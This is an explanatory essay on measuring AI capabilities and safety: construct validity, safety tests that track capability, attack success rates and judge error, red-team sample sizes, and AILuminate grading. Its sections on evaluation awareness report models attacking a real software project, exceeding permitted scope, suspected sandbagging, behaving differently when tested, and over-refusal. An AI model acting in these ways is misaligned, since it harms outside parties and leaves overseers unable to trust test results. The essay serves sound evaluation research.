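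Evidence about internal structure shows that items group together as the construct implies. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, one task asks about penguins listed in a table and another about a list of coloured objects. Both require a model to look up facts in a list. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 between models' scores on these two tasks, but only 0.11 between their scores on a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars.

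Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of other constructs. Models that do well on MATH, a set of competition problems, should also tend to do well on FrontierMath, another math benchmark. But if MATH scores agreed just as closely with scores on a history quiz, they would be evidence of general skill at benchmarks rather than mathematical ability in particular.

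How much weaker the agreement should be depends on a theory of how the constructs are related, which psychologists call a nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts this approach with two others. In one, researchers examine the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to its use. The other requires that the construct exists and causes the scores. Salaudeen and colleagues consider an explicit network for AI constructs vital but still missing. Without one, it is hard to say whether a correlation of 0.6 between a reasoning test and a knowledge test is suspiciously high or about right.

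### What 445 benchmark papers report

*Measuring what matters* examined how often benchmark makers provide such evidence. It began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced them to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper.

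| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on similar constructs | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned constructs whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. The 53.4% figure is also generous, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

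These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences.

The review makes eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the construct, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the construct.

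The review applies the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, as an example. These problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and the original GSM8K paper gave its own model a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic mistakes. The review proposes reducing that effect for every model by letting each one answer with an expression that a program then evaluates. It concludes that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but that the claim that it measures "logical reasoning" needs a clearer argument.

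### Ability or model size

Statistical models can look for constructs in the scores themselves. Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden abilities produce the scores on many tests, plus an error for each test. Kearns, in an Oxford master's thesis, argues that this method confuses ability with the number of parameters in a model, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes both:

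$$\text{score} = L \times \text{ability} + \text{error}, \qquad \text{ability} = w \log(\text{size}) + \text{remainder}$$

*L* is how strongly a test depends on each ability, and *w* is how fast that ability grows with size. The error term accounts for quirks a test may have, such as an awkward answer format, that should not count as part of a model's ability. Kearns also converts the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve and allow for guessing.

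Kearns fitted this statistical model to the results of 4,395 AI models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Ordinary factor analysis had found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and rose with model size. In the new analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size.

The thesis's own results suggest instead that the S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor and that model size had little to do with it. A version with the curve but without model size produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. A factor that rises with size may also be a real ability. In a school with pupils of many ages, general skill at tests would rise with age, but that would not make it a measure of age.

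Adding size made the fit to the data slightly worse on most measures, but improved it on two that balance fit against complexity. The thesis also tested prediction, by leaving out each task in turn and using the other 18 to predict the best models' scores on it:

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Abilities without an error term | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

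Both methods that estimate abilities predicted clearly better than model size alone. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. These results therefore do not show that allowing for measurement error improves predictions, though doing so is sensible in principle.

### Reasoning, knowledge and answer format

Desai and colleagues tested convergence and separation more directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the construct each was meant to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings.

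Capability benchmarks agreed with one another in one study, and, apart from tests of summarisation, two benchmarks for different capabilities agreed as closely on average as two for the same capability. The researchers also tried to predict whether models would answer individual questions correctly, using either one ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They measured success by the chance of correctly telling a right answer from a wrong one. Using separate abilities raised that chance by only 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning tests.

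Reasoning and knowledge may still be distinct. Developers may improve both at once by training larger models on more data, and the study did not control for general ability. But a lead on a "reasoning" benchmark doesn't by itself show that a model is better at reasoning specifically.

Model rankings sometimes depended more on a test's design than on what the test was meant to measure. A model's rank on one benchmark's questions about gender bias correlated much more strongly with its rank on the same benchmark's questions about race than with its rank on another benchmark's gender questions, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. Benchmarks also tended to agree when both used a language model as the grader, but all the tests with such graders were safety tests, so this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the format from the effect of what the tests were meant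 to measure.

### Safety tests that rise with capability

Separating safety from general capability matters particularly in safety tests, because a developer may present a higher score as the result of safety work when the model has only become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how many benchmarks allow this.

They took 12 capability benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale, and used the first principal component as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test, with safety scored so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

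| Safety test | Safe behaviour | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
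| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was about 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They counted GPQA as one because its makers intended it for research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, although most people use it as a science test.

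The correlations in the middle of the table are uncertain. With only 26 models, two unrelated rankings would usually have a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4. A rank correlation also doesn't show how much a safety score rises with capability. The paper says the "slope" matters too, but a reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the paper's methods section never mentions the term.

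The strongest evidence in the study doesn't depend on the number of models. It concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result. Suppose one model is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are

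$$0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.24$$

A more accurate model can look about five times better on the Brier score, a supposed measure of calibration on which lower is better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration.

### Later tests and the case for overlap

Desai and colleagues found the same tendency with newer models, but the effect was small. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with scores on tests of other safety constructs, with an average difference of 0.04 in the size of the correlation. Safety tests with the same label often disagreed, which may mean that "bias" or "refusal" covers several things.

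One pair of safety constructs, refusal and over-refusal, did separate clearly. Refusal tests check whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests check whether it also declines harmless ones. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Treating the two as separate abilities also improved predictions of individual answers more than it did for any other combination.

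*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found that models with similar scores on MMLU and GPQA could differ in safety depending on who had made them. Among 21 models, capability had a correlation of only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because half of the models tested for jailbreaks refused every request and tied for first place. Within individual companies, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged near zero. A correlation across the industry may therefore partly reflect differences between developers, and may not show what happens when one developer makes its models more capable.

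A safety test whose scores correlate strongly with capability may still be a good measure of a safety property that improves with capability. For example, a model that knows more should repeat fewer misconceptions, and its users benefit whether or not safety researchers contributed. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties exist but argue that they will probably improve anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that remain or get worse as models become more capable.

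A higher TruthfulQA score can show that a model repeats fewer common misconceptions without showing that its developer has made progress on safety. Showing progress on safety requires a comparison with equally capable models. If those models usually score 70 and a new one scores 75, safety work could explain only the extra 5 points.

### When models change and the test does not

Comparing scores across years requires the test to measure the same construct in old and new models. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies the idea to bias tests in different languages, and it applies equally to generations of models. In a simple version,

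$$\text{score} = \nu + \lambda\theta + \text{noise}$$

where *θ* is the construct, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on it, and *ν* is the score when *θ* is zero. For scores to be comparable between two groups, *ν* and *λ* must be the same in both. *Position* (2025), which criticises the use of human tests on AI, describes a weaker condition in which only *λ* is the same. Gaps within each group then have the same meaning, but scores from different groups can't be compared directly. Practice on the test task may have this effect, so a new and an old model with the same MMLU score might not know equally much.

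If *λ* changes, the test may no longer measure the same thing. ANLI is a set of language puzzles chosen because they fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that such tests may once have measured a distinct kind of robustness, but by 2024 ANLI scores correlated with general capability at 0.82.

A change in models' behaviour can alter what a score means, as happened with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. When Desai and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused to answer 666, and they counted refusals as wrong. The model could therefore score at most 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A low score from an older model that answers everything suggests that it lacks the knowledge, but Sonnet 4.5's mostly reflects refusal. Both results may reassure someone worried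 about misuse through a chatbot, but they mean very different things for someone who has the model's weights and can train the refusals away.

Checking invariance is difficult because evaluators first need to match old and new models on the construct, and they usually estimate the construct with the same kind of test. They can at least check whether the relations between tests stay the same. Desai and colleagues split their models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, and eight of their nine main findings held in both groups. The ninth had the same direction in both but was less certain because each group was small. The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal appeared in both groups, but the correlation weakened from −0.51 to −0.30. If that difference is not due to chance, a high refusal score is weaker evidence of overcaution than it used to be.

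## Comparing safety scores and attack success rates

Many safety tests try to draw forbidden behaviour out of a model and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a short program or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that conclusions drawn from comparing these rates, such as that a model with a 10% rate is safer than one with a 20% rate, often lack support. For a fair comparison, the paper argues, both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must be a valid measurement of it.

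### Estimates and estimands

The paper explains the first condition with an imaginary medical trial. After three years, 40% of the patients on the standard treatment are alive, compared with 65% of those on a new one. These figures are estimates of how many patients in general would survive on each treatment. Those unknown survival rates are called the estimands. Enrolling more patients brings the estimates closer to the estimands. But if the researchers had followed patients on the new treatment for only two years, enrolling more patients would not make the comparison fair, because two-year and three-year survival are different quantities.

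An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have and how common each goal is, what attackers know and are allowed to do, and how testers combine several attempts at the same goal. If any of these changes, the rate estimates a different quantity, even if the model stays the same.

The last of these choices is easy to miss in the term "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most studies calculate it as the share of harmful requests for which the attacker eventually gets an answer, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. The number of tries per request can differ from study to study.

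### One attempt or fifty

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each attack attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 64%. Two testers could therefore correctly report attack success rates of 2% and 64% for the same model, one measured per attempt and the other over 50 attempts.

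Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method of getting round refusals and 31% for an older one. The older method got one answer per request, while the new one got 392, from which a program picked the most promising. With 392 answers, even a 1% chance of success per answer produces at least one success 98% of the time, so the two figures do not show that the new method is better. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova's team sent 160 unmodified requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and collected 50 answers to each. The judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised method in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many attempts, though with a different judge.

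Nobody can convert a single-attempt rate into a 50-attempt rate from the average alone, because the result depends on how the successes are spread across requests:

| Chance of success per attempt | Single-attempt rate | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 64% |
| 4% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 44% |
| 100% for 2% of requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% |
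| 100% for 5% of requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% |

The model in the last row looks worse than the one in the first row if testers make one attempt, and far better if they make 50. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to users who ask once and give up, and the 50-attempt rate to a determined attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the settings that control randomness in Llama 2. The single-attempt rate stayed around 20% for most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts changed greatly.

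### Errors by the judge

Even if two rates estimate the same quantity, the judge can distort them differently. Let α be the true failure rate, *T* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *F* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported rate for single attempts is

$$\text{reported rate} = T\alpha + F(1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose the same judge marks two models, but finds the answers of one easier to assess than those of the other:

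| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 12% |
| Real failures that the judge catches | 90% | 80% |
| Safe answers that the judge wrongly flags | 5% | 2% |
| Reported failure rate | 13.5% | 11.4% |

Model A is safer but looks worse. Testing more prompts would only make the two wrong figures more precise. The comparison can still be misleading when the judge is equally accurate on both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time and the judge is right on about 80% of each model's answers, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly missed failures for the first model and mostly false alarms for the second.

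Real judges can be less accurate on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Other research has found that language models tend to favour their own output when acting as judges.

If evaluators know *T* and *F* for each model, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

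$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - F}{T - F}$$

This gives back 10% for model A and 12% for model B. But people have to estimate *T* and *F* by checking a sample of each model's answers, and small samples make those estimates imprecise. If they check 100 safe answers from model A, their estimate of *F* could easily be off by about 2 points in either direction. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 8% to 12%, so it would still be unclear which model has the lower rate. False alarms matter most for very safe models, because even a model that never failed would have a reported rate of 5% with model A's judge.

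A test can also include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The study that used these requests had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model that helps with harmless requests is working as intended, so a high rate in this category is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

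Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, can still be useful without valid rates. Chouldechova and colleagues note that it often serves to show that a fault exists. One confirmed example is enough for that, whatever the rate.

### When a test finds no failures

A model that shows no failures in testing can still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 trials, this chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%. Evaluators who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials.

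Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this mathematics to work out which claims a test of a given size can support. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts:

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts find no failure | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
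| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For failures as rare as those in the last row, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks. Developers can do the calculation before they run a test.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. Two models that show no failures on a few hundred prompts could easily differ by a factor of ten in their true failure rates.

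Kaur also expresses results as a change in the odds. If a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same clean run multiplies them by only 1.3. Kaur adds that, in the first case, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. That is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would typically fail two or three times in that many prompts.

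All these figures apply only to independent trials, but many benchmarks contain several versions of the same request. If the prompts come in groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. When an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, the whole series of prompts counts as one trial.

Developers do not always make clear what they counted. In the system card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but it had collected five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the share of harmful responses could be between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

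A high attack success rate does not by itself make a test informative. Suppose a procedure produces a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds no failure, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. If the procedure instead produces a failure in 85% of acceptable models, finding none lowers the odds by only a third. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to try their procedure on a model known to have the fault and report how often they find it. That check would overstate the value of finding no failure if the model being evaluated could tell it was being tested.

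### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a particular problem when comparing releases, because a newer model may behave better in a test only because it is better at recognizing one. Even with the same test and judge, the score can shift from measuring how the model behaves in general to measuring how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

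The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, encountered this problem while investigating one of its own tests. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and tried to insert malicious code into a real, unrelated software project. To find out whether this was an isolated case, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

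| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
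| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two models scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so its safety result might be worse in an easier setting. Opus 5.5 mostly judged the attack to be wrong.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit better alignment (whether a model acts as intended) for the fall from 60% with Mythos 5 to almost nothing with later Claude models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models considered this far more often and were better at identifying the purpose of the exercise when the researchers asked them afterwards. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether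 training or awareness of being tested explains the fall.

Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and attacks at a fixed rate when it does not. If it recognises 90% of the scenarios, a true rate of 3% would be measured as 0.3%. A model as ready to attack as Mythos 5 would have to recognise 99.5% of the scenarios to score 0.3%. Test awareness could therefore make a real improvement look much larger than it is, but it could explain the whole fall in attack rates only if the newer models recognised nearly every scenario. That is hard to rule out, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

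Dropping the runs in which a model mentions a test does not solve the problem either, because the remaining scenarios may be unusual and would differ between models. For example, they may give the model less opportunity to attack.

### When models think nothing is real

A model may also believe that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is testing its alignment. This can distort the score in the other direction, because the model may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score of 32% may overstate how often it would attack in a real setting. Järviniemi and colleagues still regard the attacks as violations, because the instructions did not allow them even in a simulation.

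OpenAI's and AISI's tests rank GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a new evaluation, built after an incident involving Hugging Face, of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when given a very hard or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's scenarios, Sol attacked in 7% of runs and Astra in 32%. Both results can be accurate because the tests count different things. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, also questions OpenAI's headline alignment test because Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. Such awareness could have lowered Astra's rate in one test and raised it in the other. Neither figure alone is enough to conclude that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

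OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are therefore a sign of "losing ground". That follows only if awareness improves behaviour on these tests, because the newer model should then have scored better. Awareness could instead have no effect, or make models more reckless because they think nothing is real, and the scores alone cannot distinguish these cases.

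In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model that detects it is being tested could look safer by doing badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of this because OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The tests differed, though, so the disagreement is only weak evidence of sandbagging.

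### Attempts to correct for awareness

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants at an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. According to a summary by Nexairi Mentis, the models could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use, and Claude Opus 4.5 Preview showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than the older Sonnet 4.5. Awareness therefore does not have to rise with every release, and a realistic test can make a clean result more convincing. But later models may recognise a test that the models of early 2026 did not, so evaluators have to check its realism again for each new model.

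Developers can also base tests on real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

AISI also replayed its own incident. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted models from a summary of the original run, just before the malicious code went out, and simulated what followed. They gave the models up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged this when asked, but it continued the attack in every sample. A safety score based only on the model's answers would have improved while its behaviour stayed the same. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it was aware of the simulation too often for them to trust the comparison.

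Replays have an estimand of their own, as the different figures for Mythos 5 show:

| What the evaluator counted | Rate for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Original AISI runs with any unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI's simulated challenges in which it tried to deliver malicious code | 60% |
| Anthropic's replays, from one point in the transcript, in which it began the attack | 83% |

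The first figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and the last from Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic's replays began when the model was already well on the way to an attack, so we should expect a high rate. The replays are still useful for comparing models, since three other models started from a similar point and attacked in 0–13% of runs. Early news coverage made a weaker comparison between 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) pointed out that these were counts, not rates. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions, and AISI had not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

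Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model recognised the test. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a model needs more work, but it does not produce a corrected rate that evaluators could compare across releases.

### When developers change their own tests

System cards contain many behavioural tests that only the developer runs, and developers have good reasons to change them. OpenAI wrote its test of exceeding scope in response to an incident. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* shows that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 includes a section on the tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries. Anthropic had analysed an incident involving a malicious package in September. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a section called "Blocker Deception",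 which is not listed in the contents of the GPT-6 Astra card from ten weeks earlier.

A changed test can still support comparisons if the developer runs the previous model on it as well. Suppose the results in two successive cards are as follows:

| | Old test (first card) | New test (second card) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | not tested |
| Model 2 | 10% | 25% |
| Model 3 | not tested | 15% |

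Model 3 did better than model 2 on the only test they share, although comparing the newest figure from each card makes failures appear to rise from 10% to 15%. Model 3 is probably better than model 1 too, provided that the two tests measure much the same thing, but nobody can say by how much. Model 2's failure rate is half of model 1's on the old test, and model 3's is three fifths of model 2's on the new one. Multiplying these ratios would put model 3 at 6% on the old test, which is right only if the ratio between models stays the same from one test to the next. Even the order of the models can change between tests, as it did with Sol and Astra.

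OpenAI ran both Sol and Astra on its new test, so 48% and 0% are far more comparable than two figures from separate cards. The models may still have been unequally prepared, because a developer can train its next model to avoid the kind of mistake seen in an incident that happened after the older model was trained. This is a legitimate way to fix a fault, but a test built around the same incident may then show a larger improvement than users would see in other situations. A fairer test would include situations that the developer did not use to train either model.

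Comparisons between companies need a shared evaluator or shared tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, so each company's tests covered models from both. OpenAI published its findings in August, including results on jailbreaks, hallucination and scheming. The results were already dated when they appeared, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 by then. To extend such a comparison to later models, the companies would have to keep the old tests and judges, and keep the old models available to rerun whenever a test changed.

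## Grades, cut-offs and safety thresholds

People who act on a score usually need to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a company should buy a chatbot or whether a developer should add stronger safeguards to a new model. The cut score is the point on the scale where the decision changes. Small differences matter mainly near the cut score. Suppose it is 80 and the test has a standard error of 3 points. A model whose true level is 78 will pass about a quarter of the time, while one at 60 will almost never pass. Because test error can lead to wrong decisions in either direction, the right cut score depends on which mistake would do more harm, as well as on the test.

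### Other test-takers or a fixed standard

An examiner who passes the best 10% of candidates grades them against one another. A driving examiner applies a fixed standard, so everyone or no one could pass on a given day. Grading candidates against one another suits a university with only 100 places to fill, but not a nursing board, because the best 10% of a weak year may not be competent to treat patients.

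Many licensing boards set a fixed standard by the Angoff method, which the testing expert William Angoff described in 1971. Each judge on a panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. If a judge's estimates for four questions are 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, the candidate would get 2.6 right on average, so that judge's pass mark is 2.6 out of 4. The board then averages the judges' pass marks. If next year's questions are harder, the estimates and the pass mark should fall, but the standard stays the same.

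Safety testers would find this method hard to copy. Experienced nurses have worked with colleagues who were only just competent, but nobody has worked with a model known to be only just dangerous. A panel would have to guess what such a model could do.

### AILuminate's moving reference

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, combines relative grades with one fixed level. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how it works. Testers send a chatbot single prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and unqualified legal advice. A group of specially trained language models then judges which answers break the rules. The score is the percentage of violating answers, and most grades depend on how it compares with the score of a reference system:

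$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{system's violation rate}}{\text{reference system's violation rate}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded Very Good. Ratios between 0.5 and 1.5 are Good, those from 1.5 up to 3 are Fair, and those of 3 or more are Poor. Excellent requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, regardless of the reference's rate.

The reference comes from models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, which MLCommons calls accessible. It takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their two scores. As small open models become safer, a system that never changes can therefore slide from the second-best grade to the worst:

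| Reference system's violation rate | Ratio for a system with 1% violations | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | Very Good |
| 1% | 1 | Good |
| 0.5% | 2 | Fair |
| 0.3% | 3.3 | Poor |

The system in the top row has a ratio of exactly 0.5, which is the boundary for a grade of Very Good. Ghosh and colleagues include 0.5 in that grade, but MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, requires a ratio below 0.5.

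Ghosh and colleagues wanted one grade that would help non-specialists decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. They chose a moving reference so that the grade would reflect what developers can achieve with present technology. As the reference improves, a system needs a better score to earn the same grade. Setting the reference at the worse of the two best scores also guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better.

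Grading against a reference also partly cancels the judge's errors, because the same judge scores both systems. If the judge misses a fifth of all violations, both rates fall by a fifth and the ratio stays the same. False alarms cancel less well. Suppose the judge catches every violation but also flags 2% of safe answers. If a system's true violation rate is 3% and the reference's is 1%, their reported rates will be about 4.9% and 3.0%. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.7, and the grade rises from Poor to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues designed their judge to miss as few violations as possible, accepting many false alarms in return, so its most common errors are the kind that the ratio cancels least. They consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have seen, and warn that a system's margin of error can span several grades.

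The choice of reference matters as much as the judge. MLCommons' results page lists 15 systems, all from 2024. Four are Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. One of the Very Good systems is Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Its grade means that its violation rate was at most about half the reference rate. If MLCommons had used the best accessible system as the reference instead of the second best, every system's ratio to the reference would have at least roughly doubled, and a system that only matched the old reference would have dropped from Good to Fair or lower. The grades also apply to whole systems, not just models. Two Mistral models were Fair by themselves and Good with a filter on their output.

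None of the 15 systems was graded Excellent. The official test has about 12,000 private prompts, so the 0.1% limit for that grade allows about 12 violating answers. If the judge wrongly flagged more than one in a thousand safe answers, even a system that never broke the rules would miss the grade. The grade therefore depends on the prompts and the judge, though not on how other systems perform.

The relative and absolute rules would also conflict if small open models became very safe. If the reference rate fell to 0.2%, a system would need a rate of 0.1% or less to be Very Good, but that would already make it Excellent, so no system could be graded Very Good. At a reference rate of 0.03%, the only possible grades would be Excellent and Poor. MLCommons would have to revise the scale well before then.

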